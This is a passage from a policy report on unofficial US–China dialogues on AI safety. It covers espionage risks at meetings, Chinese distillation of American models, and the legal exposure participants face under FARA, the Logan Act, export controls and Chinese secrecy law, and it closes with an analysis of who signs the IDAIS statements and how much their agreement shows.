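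Both institutions therefore have contact with the Chinese hosts of the Brookings dialogue. This doesn't show that either one sends people to that dialogue, or that anyone at the Tsinghua events was collecting intelligence. But an American at such a meeting should assume that a CICIR analyst may report to the MSS.

A participant whose reports go to an intelligence ministry can be useful for some purposes. If an organiser wants Chinese leaders to hear an American warning about AI, telling such a participant may be a good way to reach them, provided the American knows about the connection and chooses their words accordingly. A participant who hides the connection is more dangerous, because the others can't allow for it.

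### What someone could steal from a laptop

A laptop taken to a conference may hold emails, contact lists, draft papers and saved passwords, though it is unlikely to hold the weights of a frontier model. Someone who gets a few minutes with the laptop in a hotel room might copy these files or install software that keeps working after the owner goes home. Hackers can also reach the laptop through the hotel's network. In 2014 the security company Kaspersky described a campaign called DarkHotel, in which attackers infected the computers of business executives staying at luxury hotels in Asia. Kaspersky didn't attribute the campaign to China, but any capable intelligence service could use the same method.

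The possible harm from a compromised laptop depends mainly on whose it is. A retired diplomat's files might embarrass a few people, but an engineer's password could let a spy into a company's internal systems, which would reveal far more than the engineer would say in conversation.

### How much a closed meeting adds

Chinese developers have much better ways to learn from American AI than attending safety meetings. They can read published papers and download open-weight models. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers also work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Kai-Fu Lee, the first head of the laboratory Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI.

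Washington worries most about leakage through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned of foreign campaigns to copy American models this way, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

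On 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly sent their requests through cloud providers and a grey market of intermediaries to get around limits on access from China. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot alone copied from 18 American models.

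The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. The Straits Times reports that Beijing called the accusation "groundless". A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Standard as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation had become mainstream in Chinese industry and that Beijing was encouraging it. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. According to the review, distillation isn't illegal in itself and can't reproduce everything a leading model can do.

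A meeting produces very little text by comparison. If people talk for 12 hours at 150 words a minute, they say about 108,000 words, or roughly 140,000 tokens. It would take about 7,000 such meetings to produce a billion tokens.

But a scientist who says "we tried that for six months and it didn't work" could save a rival six months with one remark, and no number of questions to a public model would reliably reveal the same thing. People also know about plans, unreleased systems and security weaknesses. A closed meeting can therefore reveal information that the other routes don't, but IAPS's criteria would keep most of that information off the agenda. If participants follow the criteria, the meeting should add very little to what Chinese developers can already learn about building AI.

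Recruitment is the more serious danger, since one recruited participant could pass on secrets for years. But people can also be recruited at academic conferences, through consulting work or on LinkedIn, so cancelling the dialogues would remove only a small part of the danger.

### What Washington can learn

Information also flows towards the United States. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event in July 2026 that dialogue gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that other former officials also thought talks would serve American security, even if they were just talk for its own sake.

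Chu was discussing official talks, but her argument may apply even better to unofficial ones. American AI companies and officials argue in public, so a Chinese analyst can learn a lot about their plans from Beijing. Chinese AI is fairly open technically too, because many companies release their models' weights. It is much harder to find out what Chinese officials fear and which experts they listen to, and a long conversation with a well-connected professor can help with both.

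But the professor may be cautious, or may repeat what Beijing wants Americans to believe. Chu also asked why Washington would give up the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese security official could quote that remark as a reason to keep scientists at home. If both sides treat the meetings mainly as a way to collect intelligence, participants will say less and the meetings will do less for safety.

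### Safeguards

Organisers have several ways to reduce these risks, though none works against all of them.

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An agenda limited to public information | Accidental leaks during sessions | Conversations at dinner |
| Checks on partners' identity, military ties and place on sanctions lists | Work with people or institutions that a government has already flagged | Intelligence officers who pose as scholars |
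| Meetings in neutral countries | Easy access by either government to rooms and networks | Approaches online afterwards |
| Travel money from an independent funder | Dependence on the host | Later offers of paid work |
| Temporary phones and laptops with no sensitive files | Theft of documents and passwords | Anything participants say |
| Debriefings after the meeting | False impressions of the rival, and suspicious approaches that go unreported | A participant who lies |
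| A public list of delegates | Secret contacts | Recruiters who read the list |

According to Green, Chinese intelligence services prefer to meet sources inside China and often pay for their travel, so a neutral venue matters. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations published its delegate list after meeting in Beijing. IAPS suggests debriefings to help participants notice if they have come home with an exaggerated idea of what the other side can do. Universities often check foreign research partners, partly to comply with export controls, and organisers can do the same with delegates.

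The off-the-record rule that most dialogues use does little to guard against spying. It stops participants from quoting each other in public, but a participant who works for an intelligence service will report the conversation anyway.

The hardest choice for organisers is whether to include company engineers, who could contribute most to planning for an AI incident but also hold the most sensitive information. In a review of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, engineers could limit themselves to what OpenAI and Hugging Face have published.

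## Legal exposure of participants

Discussing only published information protects an engineer legally, because American export controls mostly exempt it. But other laws apply to people who advise foreigners, carry their messages or accept their money. None of these laws bans unofficial dialogues, and no American appears to have faced charges for taking part in one on AI safety. Participants still have reasons to worry, particularly since President Trump began describing opponents of AI as traitors who please China.

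### The Logan Act

The Logan Act (18 U.S.C. 953) is probably the least important of the laws that could apply to participants, although it sounds the most threatening. Congress passed it in 1799, after George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor, went to Paris on his own initiative to try to prevent a war with France. It forbids American citizens to deal with a foreign government without authority if they intend to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. The maximum penalty is three years in prison. Citizens may still seek redress from a foreign government for an injury to them, but the act has no exemption for scholars.

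Scientists who present red lines to Chinese officials, as the IDAIS participants did in Beijing, want to influence what China does. They are probably not intervening in a dispute between China and the United States, though they would come much closer to doing so if they urged China to retaliate against American chip controls.

Prosecutors have obtained only two indictments under the Logan Act, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions. In 1964 a federal judge doubted that its wording was clear enough to be constitutional. A prosecutor would struggle to win a case under the Act, even though a senator can easily accuse someone of violating it.

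### The Foreign Agents Registration Act

FARA is a more serious concern because it covers so much. It defines a "foreign principal" as a foreign government, a foreign political party, or almost any person or organisation abroad (Justice Department, *FARA Index and Act*), so a Chinese university and an Australian charity both qualify.

An American becomes a foreign principal's agent by acting at its "order" or "request," or under its "direction or control," and doing certain things inside the United States, such as trying to influence American policy or representing the principal's interests before US officials. The agent must register within ten days, disclose payments and activities, and file updates every six months. King & Spalding's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty First Century* points out that even an unpaid person can be an agent.

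Registered agents can continue their work. Someone who wilfully fails to register faces up to five years in prison, and the department can ask a court to order compliance.

Section 613(e) exempts people who engage only in genuine religious, academic, scientific or artistic activities. Two laboratories could compare tests for self-replication under this exemption, even if a Chinese university had asked for the comparison. But the department's regulations deny it to anyone who also engages in political activities for the foreign principal. Supporters value the dialogues largely for their influence on policy, so the exemption is least likely to cover the dialogues that might be most useful.

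Another exemption covers activities "not serving predominantly a foreign interest". An American who argues for safeguards that would protect both countries could reasonably claim it, but might first have to persuade the department that it applies.

Legal exposure also depends heavily on what counts as a request, which a federal appeals court in 1982 placed somewhere between a command and a plea. An American participant probably does not become an agent when a Tsinghua professor remarks that senators ought to hear about a proposal, but may become one if the professor asks them to take three points to a particular senator.

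A related statute, 18 U.S.C. 951, makes it a crime to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the Attorney General, with a maximum penalty of ten years in prison. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), these cases usually involve clandestine behaviour, information gathering or the purchase of technology. The statute exempts lawful commercial transactions but has no academic exemption. Yeo, the doctoral student who bought reports from Americans, pleaded guilty to violating section 951.

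### Who has faced charges

Prosecutors rarely used FARA for most of its history. Barry's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026) counts seven prosecutions between 1966 and 2015, only one of which ended in a conviction at trial. Enforcement picked up after Russia interfered in the 2016 election, and the Justice Department has since brought several dozen criminal FARA charges, according to Covington's *FARA A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026).

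The people recently prosecuted as foreign agents have little in common with scientists discussing AI. Mondaq's *FARA's Future*, an overview by the law firm WilmerHale, describes two cases from May 2026. A jury convicted David Rivera, a former congressman, of secretly lobbying for Venezuela under a $50 million contract. Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty under section 951 to running a purported news site that published material at the direction of Chinese officials. In November a grand jury indicted a Russian accused of spying on a technology and defence company in Silicon Valley, according to the Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026).

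The case of Sue Mi Terry, a think-tank expert on Korea, is more relevant to participants in unofficial dialogues. According to Mayer Brown's (2024) summary of the indictment, prosecutors alleged that she gave South Korean intelligence officers access, information and advocacy for more than a decade and published articles containing phrases the South Korean government had supplied. In return she allegedly received luxury handbags, expensive meals and money for her think tank. The Justice Department's *Recent Cases* puts the think-tank money at more than $37,000.

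Foreign hosts of Track II dialogues routinely pay for dinners, and think tanks accept foreign money and repeat what their experts heard abroad, but intelligence officers do not normally give participants handbags. The safest way for such an expert to differ from the person described in the indictment is to decide for themselves what to say and to disclose who paid.

### FARA policy in 2025 and 2026

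On 5 February 2025 the new Attorney General, Pam Bondi, issued a memorandum telling prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA and section 951 only for conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement* reports that she wanted the FARA staff to concentrate on civil enforcement and guidance. In August a judge let prosecutors drop a FARA-related charge against Congressman Henry Cuellar because of the memorandum, according to Mondaq's *FARA Enforcement Update*.

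Academics have had less reason for reassurance since September 2025, when Trump issued NSPM-7, a presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism and political violence. According to Mondaq's *FARA Enforcement In 2025*, it directs federal task forces to look for FARA violations by non-governmental organisations and by Americans with "close ties to foreign governments, agents, citizens, foundations, or influence networks".

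Anyone who has attended the same dialogue for five years has close ties to foreign citizens, but the memorandum concerns support for domestic terrorism, and discussing AI tests in Shanghai has nothing to do with that. Participants are at risk because officials might interpret the category broadly enough to include them.

The Justice Department also publishes advisory opinions on whether a requester's plans would require registration. In *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach*, Morrison Foerster interprets the 2025 opinions as a continued effort to widen the law. So the department was narrowing criminal enforcement while apparently taking a broader view of who had to register.

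The Justice Department may soon change its regulations under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). In August 2026 it announced that it was considering a final rule based on many of its January 2025 proposals, but it gave no date. Covington expects wider exemptions for corporations and law firms and no longer expects a very strict rule. On 23 November, *Companies Can Prepare For Likely Changes To FARA Regime* (Bowman and Ginsburg, 2026) still called the changes likely. The department's announced aims did not include a clearer academic exemption.

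Participants also can't rely on one administration's policy. Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026) notes that the limitation period is five years, so a later administration could charge people for conduct that this one ignores. Someone who broke the law by briefing a senator in December 2026 could still face charges in late 2031, almost three years into the next presidency.

### The warning of September 2026

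On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department issued a press release about the penalties for unregistered foreign agents. The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents* quotes it at length. The duty to register applies to people who act "at the direction or control of a foreign government or foreign principal". It can cover public activities, such as demonstrations, done as a foreign power's agent. The department promised not to interfere with constitutionally protected speech and advised anyone unsure to consult a lawyer or ask for an advisory opinion.

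Some press accounts made the warning sound much broader. Klippenstein (2026) wrote in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* that anyone who furthered the "goals" of a foreign power in a public activity had to notify the government or risk prosecution. This leaves out the most important condition, that the person must be acting as an agent. A scientist who wants limits on AI for her own reasons doesn't have to register just because Beijing wants the same limits.

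The warning in the press release mentions only direction or control, but FARA also covers acts at a foreign principal's request. A participant who read only the press release could therefore underestimate the risk.

Klippenstein has a better argument about the timing. On 14 September, two days before the warning, Trump posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China. In another post he called people who say AI will destroy the world "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". The warning didn't identify any protests, but lawyers also suspected that protesters were the target. Izant and Turgeon (2026) titled their article *DOJ's Unusual Warning Puts Protests In FARA Crosshairs*.

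### Accusations that AI critics serve China

Members of Congress had made similar accusations in June. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on opposition to American data centres. According to Fox News, he was responding to a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. The report blamed Chinese state media, foreign-funded advocacy organisations and groups that receive money from Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai. Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on the subject a few days earlier.

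Cotton complained that nobody in the network had faced charges under FARA. The Justice Department may have neglected the matter, or it may have had no evidence of foreign direction, and Singham's politics and his address in Shanghai aren't enough to tell which.

The accusations extended to two Chinese participants in the dialogues, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who had both signed the IDAIS red lines in Beijing. Cotton mentioned Xue's affiliation with Tsinghua in his letter, and Fox News described both men, who spoke at a panel Senator Sanders organised, as close to the Communist Party. Neither Fox News nor Klippenstein reports that Cotton, the House Republicans or Trump named an American participant in IDAIS or the Brookings dialogue.

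Several of the Western scientists who signed the IDAIS statements would fit Trump's description of people who say AI will destroy the world. They could reasonably wonder whether officials would treat a joint text with Chinese colleagues as evidence that Beijing was directing them. The text would be weak evidence on its own, because people can sign the same statement without taking orders from one another.

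### Export controls

The Export Administration Regulations apply to information as well as goods. If an American gives a Chinese citizen certain unpublished technology or source code, this counts as an export to China (a "deemed export") even if both are in California. The rule doesn't apply if the recipient is a permanent resident of the United States.

US export controls apply to information only if people need it to develop, produce or use a product, so they don't cover an opinion on how to regulate AI. An American may need a licence to share even fairly ordinary technology with someone who works for an organisation on the Entity List, such as BAAI. But the list doesn't stop Americans from meeting the organisation's staff or signing a statement with them.

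The regulations exclude published information and the results of research that scientists are free to publish. They also let an author send a draft to foreign co-authors if the intention is to publish it, and they give similar protection to talks at conferences open to the interested public. Confidentiality makes participants in a private dialogue more candid, but it can also reduce their legal protection. For example, a company engineer who describes a secret training method in a private dialogue can't rely on the rule for open conferences.

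A wilful violation of US export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, and civil fines don't require proof of wilfulness. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, under related controls on military technology for exporting data from an Air Force drone project. He had shared data with Chinese and Iranian graduate students and carried some to China, and was sentenced to four years in prison. A dialogue on red lines doesn't require participants to share anything like that data.

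### Disclosure rules for research grants

A January 2021 law also requires scientists applying for federal grants to list all their current and pending research support, including support from abroad. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from federally funded projects. The act protects attendance at international conferences and other open scientific exchanges, unless they are funded or organised by institutions on certain Pentagon lists.

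The common federal form covers travel paid for by an outside party if the applicant will spend the time on research. Two days of policy discussion in Shanghai would probably not count, but a month in a laboratory there would. Agencies and universities can require more. Scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health, for instance, must generally tell their universities about sponsored travel related to their work.

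A funding agency can end a researcher's grant or bar them from new ones if their disclosure form is incomplete. Deliberately making a false statement to the government can bring up to five years in prison. Under the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecutors brought several such cases against academics, with mixed results. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his ties to a Chinese university and recruitment programme. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after arresting him.

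Grant disclosure rules apply to more people than the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) does because almost every scientist with a grant has to fill in the forms. They are also the easiest to obey, since a participant who reports the trip before leaving removes most of the risk.

### Chinese law

Chinese participants face harsher and vaguer laws. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to documents and data "related to national security and interests". It doesn't define those interests, and it has no academic exemption. Security officers can inspect a suspect's electronic devices. Prison terms for espionage run from three years to life.

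China revised its State Secrets Law in February 2024 to add protection for "work secrets", information that isn't a state secret but could do harm if it leaked. People with access to state secrets need permission to go abroad, and restrictions continue for a time after they leave their posts. A Chinese professor who advises a ministry on AI may therefore need permission to attend a dialogue abroad, and may not be sure which of the ministry's worries they can legally mention there.

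Dong Yuyu, a Chinese newspaper editor and former fellow at Harvard, often met foreign diplomats and scholars. Police detained him in 2022 while he was having lunch with a Japanese diplomat, and in 2024 a Beijing court sentenced him to seven years in prison for espionage. His family said the court had treated the Japanese diplomats he met as agents of an espionage organisation. By that reasoning, even an ordinary conversation with a foreigner could lead to prosecution if the authorities later objected to that person.

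Foreign scholars can also be detained. In 2019 China detained Nobu Iwatani, a Japanese historian visiting Beijing at the invitation of a state academy, for about two months. An invitation from a respectable institution therefore doesn't guarantee that the security services will approve of a visitor.

China can also stop people from leaving. The Counter-Espionage Law permits exit bans on people suspected of spying and on Chinese citizens who might harm national security once abroad. Other laws allow bans on foreigners involved in criminal cases or unresolved lawsuits. In 2025 China prevented a US Commerce Department employee and a Wells Fargo banker from leaving. Such cases are rare compared with the number of visitors, but the Commerce Department case may worry Americans who have worked in government.

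For Chinese AI experts, informal instructions may matter as much as any statute. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The advice was not a complete ban, but those who traveled were to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. Officials reportedly worried that travelers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain them as a bargaining chip. Canada had arrested the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou at Washington's request in 2018.

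That last instruction means some Chinese participants may have to report to their government. The advice seems to have allowed meetings elsewhere, since Tsinghua scientists took part in the April 2026 IDAIS session in London.

### Britain's registration scheme

A meeting in London may also fall under Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which opened on 1 July 2025. The scheme requires people to register within 28 days if a foreign power directs them to influence British politics, for example by lobbying ministers or MPs. The maximum penalty for failing to register is two years in prison. An "enhanced tier" covers almost any activity that a listed government directs, with penalties of up to five years. Britain put Russia and Iran on that tier when the scheme opened, but not China.

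The UK's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme has no general exemption for academics, but its main tier is narrower than the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) because it concerns foreign powers, not every foreign person or organisation. Scientists who tell MPs their own views on AI don't have to register, but they would if the Chinese government had told them to lobby those MPs. The scheme is too new to have much of an enforcement record.

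### A trip to Shanghai, step by step

Suppose an American computer scientist with a federal grant accepts free flights and a hotel from a think tank in Shanghai. While there, she helps write a joint statement on AI testing with staff from an institute on the Entity List. A month later, at the think tank's request, she explains the statement to Senate staff in Washington.

A researcher who accepts a free trip to Shanghai is subject to her university's disclosure rules and perhaps those of the agency that funds her. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) doesn't yet apply, because she hasn't done anything for the host inside the United States, but the payment could later be used as evidence of a relationship. Taking her laptop to China may count as an export if it holds unpublished controlled technology. While in Shanghai she is also subject to Chinese secrecy law, so accepting documents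 that aren't public could put her at legal risk.

The Entity List is relevant to the joint statement, but it probably doesn't prevent her from exchanging drafts with the institute's staff, because the text is intended for publication. She would face legal trouble if, over dinner, she explained an unpublished method that her industrial partner uses to protect its models. The Logan Act would be relevant, in theory, only if the statement were meant to influence the Chinese government in a dispute with the United States.

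The Senate briefing is the step most likely to create a duty to register under FARA. She is acting in the United States, at a foreign organisation's request, to influence policy, and it doesn't matter that nobody paid her for the briefing. She probably can't use the academic exemption. She could argue that the briefing mainly serves an American interest, but a careful lawyer would want to settle that before the meeting. If the think tank is part of the Chinese government and controls what she says, section 951 could also apply.

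She could avoid most of the problem by declining the request. If Senate staff invited her independently, or she decided on her own to tell them about the statement, she could give a nearly identical briefing without becoming the think tank's agent. She should still tell them who paid for her trip so they can better judge her advice, but telling them doesn't replace registration if she is an agent.

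Çuhadar and Dayton found that direct contact with official negotiators was among the best ways for an unofficial group to influence policy. But for an American participant, such contact is also the part of the process with the most legal risk if a foreign host has asked for it. Organisers can reduce the risk by leaving briefings of officials to the American side and recording who proposed them.

### Prosecution and deterrence

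The scientist's chance of going to prison is tiny. Prosecutors would have to prove that she wilfully failed to register, and a department with espionage cases to pursue would be unlikely to prosecute a dispute over one briefing. Civil enforcement isn't always effective either. In 2020 the department told AJ+, an affiliate of the broadcaster Al Jazeera, to register within 30 days. The Mondaq update on enforcement noted that more than five years later AJ+ had neither registered nor been sued.

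The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) can discourage people even without a conviction. In 1951 the Justice Department used it to prosecute the writer W.E.B. Du Bois and four colleagues for circulating an international petition against nuclear weapons, which had over 2.5 million American signatures according to Mondaq's *A Look Back*. The judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence, but by then the defendants were seen as Soviet sympathisers, and their organisation had closed within months of its founding. Congress narrowed the definition of an agent in 1966, so the same case would be harder to bring today.

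A threat takes the government even less effort than a failed prosecution. In May 2026 an official White House account suggested that the journalist Tim Miller should register under FARA after he shared a summary of an Iranian television report. Reason's *Does Reporting Bad News About the Iran War* (2026) argues that this was far outside the law and that the administration was exploiting FARA's vagueness to frighten critics. A well-known journalist can ignore such a post more easily than a junior researcher whose visa or grant is up for renewal.

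Earlier investigations have made scientists fearful. In a survey by Xie and colleagues, *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), 72% of about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States said they did not feel safe as researchers. Worried academics may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower, but the fear still extended far beyond the few dozen academics whom the government had charged.

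Institutions can also overreact to legal risk. After the US government put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the engineering society IEEE stopped the company's employees from reviewing papers. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. A university lawyer who has never heard of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) might advise a professor not to attend, since the university gains little from the trip and would have to deal with any scandal.

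### Whom the laws keep away

American law puts the most pressure on company engineers, who know about export-controlled technology; scientists, who depend on federal grants; and Chinese-American researchers, who have seen colleagues investigated. For small organisations, advice from a specialist in the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) may cost more than the flights. Retired officials and large think tanks are better placed because they usually have lawyers or experience with such rules. Prominent critics of the administration may also hesitate to take part, even when they have done nothing that would require registration.

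Chinese law gives the authorities more direct control. They can refuse permission to travel and make an unapproved conversation feel dangerous even if it is harmless. Beijing has the strongest reason to keep at home the people with the most useful knowledge, such as the staff of leading AI companies and officials who handle secrets. An approved scholar from a state university can travel more easily.

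The Chinese system is more severe than the American one. An American can ask the Justice Department for an opinion in advance, challenge it in court and criticise it in the newspapers, while a Chinese participant has no comparable protection from the security services. But both countries' laws make attendance hardest for the engineers who know the most about unreleased models.

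## Who is in the room and how far they are from power

Most people on the published participant lists are scientists, policy scholars and former officials, and few are company engineers. What these participants can achieve depends on whether their governments listen to them, which differs a good deal between Beijing and Washington.

### Who signed the IDAIS statements

The lists that IDAIS published for its first four meetings contain 106 signatures from 58 people.

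| Meeting | Signatories | Had signed before |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | 19 | – |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 11 (46%) |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 16 (52%) |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 21 (66%) |

Six people signed all four statements: Yao, Bengio, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum. FAR.AI's page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, also lists Zhang Ya-Qin as a signatory in Venice, which would make seven. All four founders signed again in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua IIIS.

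The share of returning signatories has grown partly because every meeting adds to the number of people who could come back, so the growth does not by itself show that the group is closing to newcomers. Three of the 21 returning signatories in Shanghai also worked for the Safe AI Forum, so they were there as organisers. IDAIS has a stable core, but the other participants change, and 30 of the 58 signatories signed only once.

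About 30 of the 58 signatories work mainly at universities or research institutes, and most of those are computer scientists. Only five have a listed job at a company that builds large AI models. Two are from Zhipu AI, one is from ByteDance, one is from the Chinese start-up StepFun, and one, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, is from an American developer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have nobody on the lists. A few signatories are former officials, including Fu Ying and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. None has a listed military post.

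Some of the names also appear on other documents. Gleave, Tang Jie of Zhipu and Brian Tse of Concordia AI were among the first to sign the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to its list of *Individual Signatories*. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed AI governance work at Open Philanthropy, a funder of Track II dialogues, was also among the first. An official who receives both texts is therefore hearing partly from the same people.

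### The policy experts' dialogues

The National Committee's digital economy dialogue listed 16 Chinese and 8 American delegates in October 2025, none of whom appears on any of the four IDAIS lists. Some institutions overlap, though. Two of the Chinese delegates, Xiao Qian and Liang Zheng, help run the Tsinghua institute directed by Xue Lan, who has signed three IDAIS statements.

Job titles can also hide how well connected someone is. Dennis Blair, who led the Americans, is listed as a visiting professor in North Carolina, but he is also a retired admiral who was President Obama's first director of national intelligence.

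None of the eight Americans worked for a company that builds frontier models. The delegations' business background shows in their agreement. Besides talks on loss of control, it recommends using Chinese batteries to power American data centres and trying out Chinese robots in American factories. The last two may be good ideas, but computer scientists would probably not have suggested them.

Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, echoed Concordia's finding that foreign policy and military experts predominate in Track II dialogues on AI. They worried that such groups would concentrate on geopolitics and neglect technical problems that scientists could help solve.

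### Kimmel's poll

Kimmel's 2026 poll is the best evidence on how differently participants and former negotiators see the prospects for official talks. He asked veterans of official US–China talks and people involved in current Track II work on AI safety to score each of his twelve topics from 1 to 5 on two measures:

- **Feasibility**: the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress on the topic, given the many ways such dialogues fail
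- **Value**: how important the topic is for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

The former negotiators and the Track II group broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, though the Track II group thought the topics were more urgent. They disagreed about feasibility. The former negotiators put only nuclear risk and repairing open-source software above 50%, while the Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. Kimmel adds that even the software work would need close cooperation.

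When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics ranked highest: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats that AI models could enable; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and renewed talks on nuclear risk. Only the nuclear risk talks were among the two topics the former negotiators considered feasible. Supporters often cite preventing terrorists from misusing AI as their best example of a shared interest, but the former negotiators did not think progress on it was more likely than not.

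The groups were probably small, since few people have done either kind of work. If each had ten members, two or three people could account for a half-point gap. The direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

There are three plausible reasons for the gap. The first is selection, because people who think talks with China are hopeless don't usually attend them. Second, experience could matter. In 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking, and anyone who worked on that agreement has seen a good text fail. Kimmel describes it as short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". Third, the Track II group may know more about what AI can do and what Chinese experts now say in private.

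If better knowledge explained the gap, it would probably be wide on some topics and narrow on others. A gap on nearly every topic looks more like a general difference in optimism, which could come from selection or experience. Ratings from people who have done both jobs, such as Kahl, would help separate selection from experience, as would ratings from newcomers before their first meeting and again two years later.

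It seems reasonable to give the former negotiators' scores more weight on feasibility, and the Track II group's more weight on which dangers matter. Kimmel's feasibility question was about what governments can do together, and the former negotiators have watched governments try. They may still be too pessimistic, because failures are memorable and many of their talks concerned trade or hacking, where the two governments' interests clash more.

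### Why agreement among invited guests is weak evidence

Organisers often present a joint statement as evidence that concern about AI is spreading in both countries. The strength of that evidence depends on whom they invited.

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that China's political elite is seriously worried about losing control of AI. Organisers invite Chinese scientists who are already worried. The meeting has a 95% chance of producing a joint statement if the elite shares the scientists' concern and 90% if it doesn't, because the scientists would sign either way.

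In 1,000 such situations, the elite would be worried in 300, and 285 of those meetings would produce a statement. The elite would not be worried in the other 700, but 630 of those meetings would also produce one. The elite would therefore be worried in 285 of the 915 cases with a statement, or 31%. The official learns almost nothing about the elite from a statement, because the chance that the elite is worried was already 30%. Five independent statements would raise the figure to 36%, but the statements aren't independent, because so many of the same people sign them.

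A failure to agree would be more informative. Only 15 of the 300 meetings and 70 of the 700 would end without a statement, so the official's estimate would fall to 18%.

Supporters reasonably reply that the Chinese government can influence who attends, so a statement may be evidence of what it tolerates. If Beijing would block half of the statements when the elite doesn't share the concern, the 90% becomes 45% and the official's estimate rises to 47.5%. But Beijing might allow a statement just because it makes China look responsible, which would push the estimate back towards 31%. Western signatories don't need Washington's permission, so their signatures are even weaker evidence of what American officials think.

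Evidence about people the organisers did not choose is more useful here. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of elite Chinese students found 43% against a worldwide six-month pause in developing large AI systems and 35% in favour. It also found that 80% thought AI would do more good than harm, but 91% wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for large models used in social services. Students don't make policy, but their answers suggest that educated opinion in China is more divided than an IDAIS statement would imply, and that it depends heavily on the question.

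In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading American laboratories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They chose to sign, so they may not be typical of their colleagues, but 1,200 people inside the industry are harder to dismiss than one Anthropic researcher at a dialogue.

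Chinese companies offer less evidence of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) looked for signatories of another public statement at eight developers. It found a few employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and none at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Zhang Peng of Zhipu, who had also signed the Beijing red lines, was the only chief executive to sign. In a 2026 essay, Tsinghua CISS counts Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as part of an emerging Chinese consensus on AI safety. It would be much better evidence if Liang himself endorsed that consensus at a dialogue than if Zhang signed another statement.

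### Access to leaders in China

Chinese participants tend to be closer to their government than American ones. Singer and colleagues write that academics are often the main conduits for policy ideas in China and that many advise senior leaders. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the expert body behind a 2021 set of ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control. Xi sent Andrew Yao a public letter of praise.

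Both men helped to build CnAISDA, China's AI safety network, which launched with eight member institutions, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). People from all of them except CCID, the industrial development body, have signed at least one IDAIS statement. A Western scientist at IDAIS therefore meets much of the group that speaks for China on AI safety abroad.

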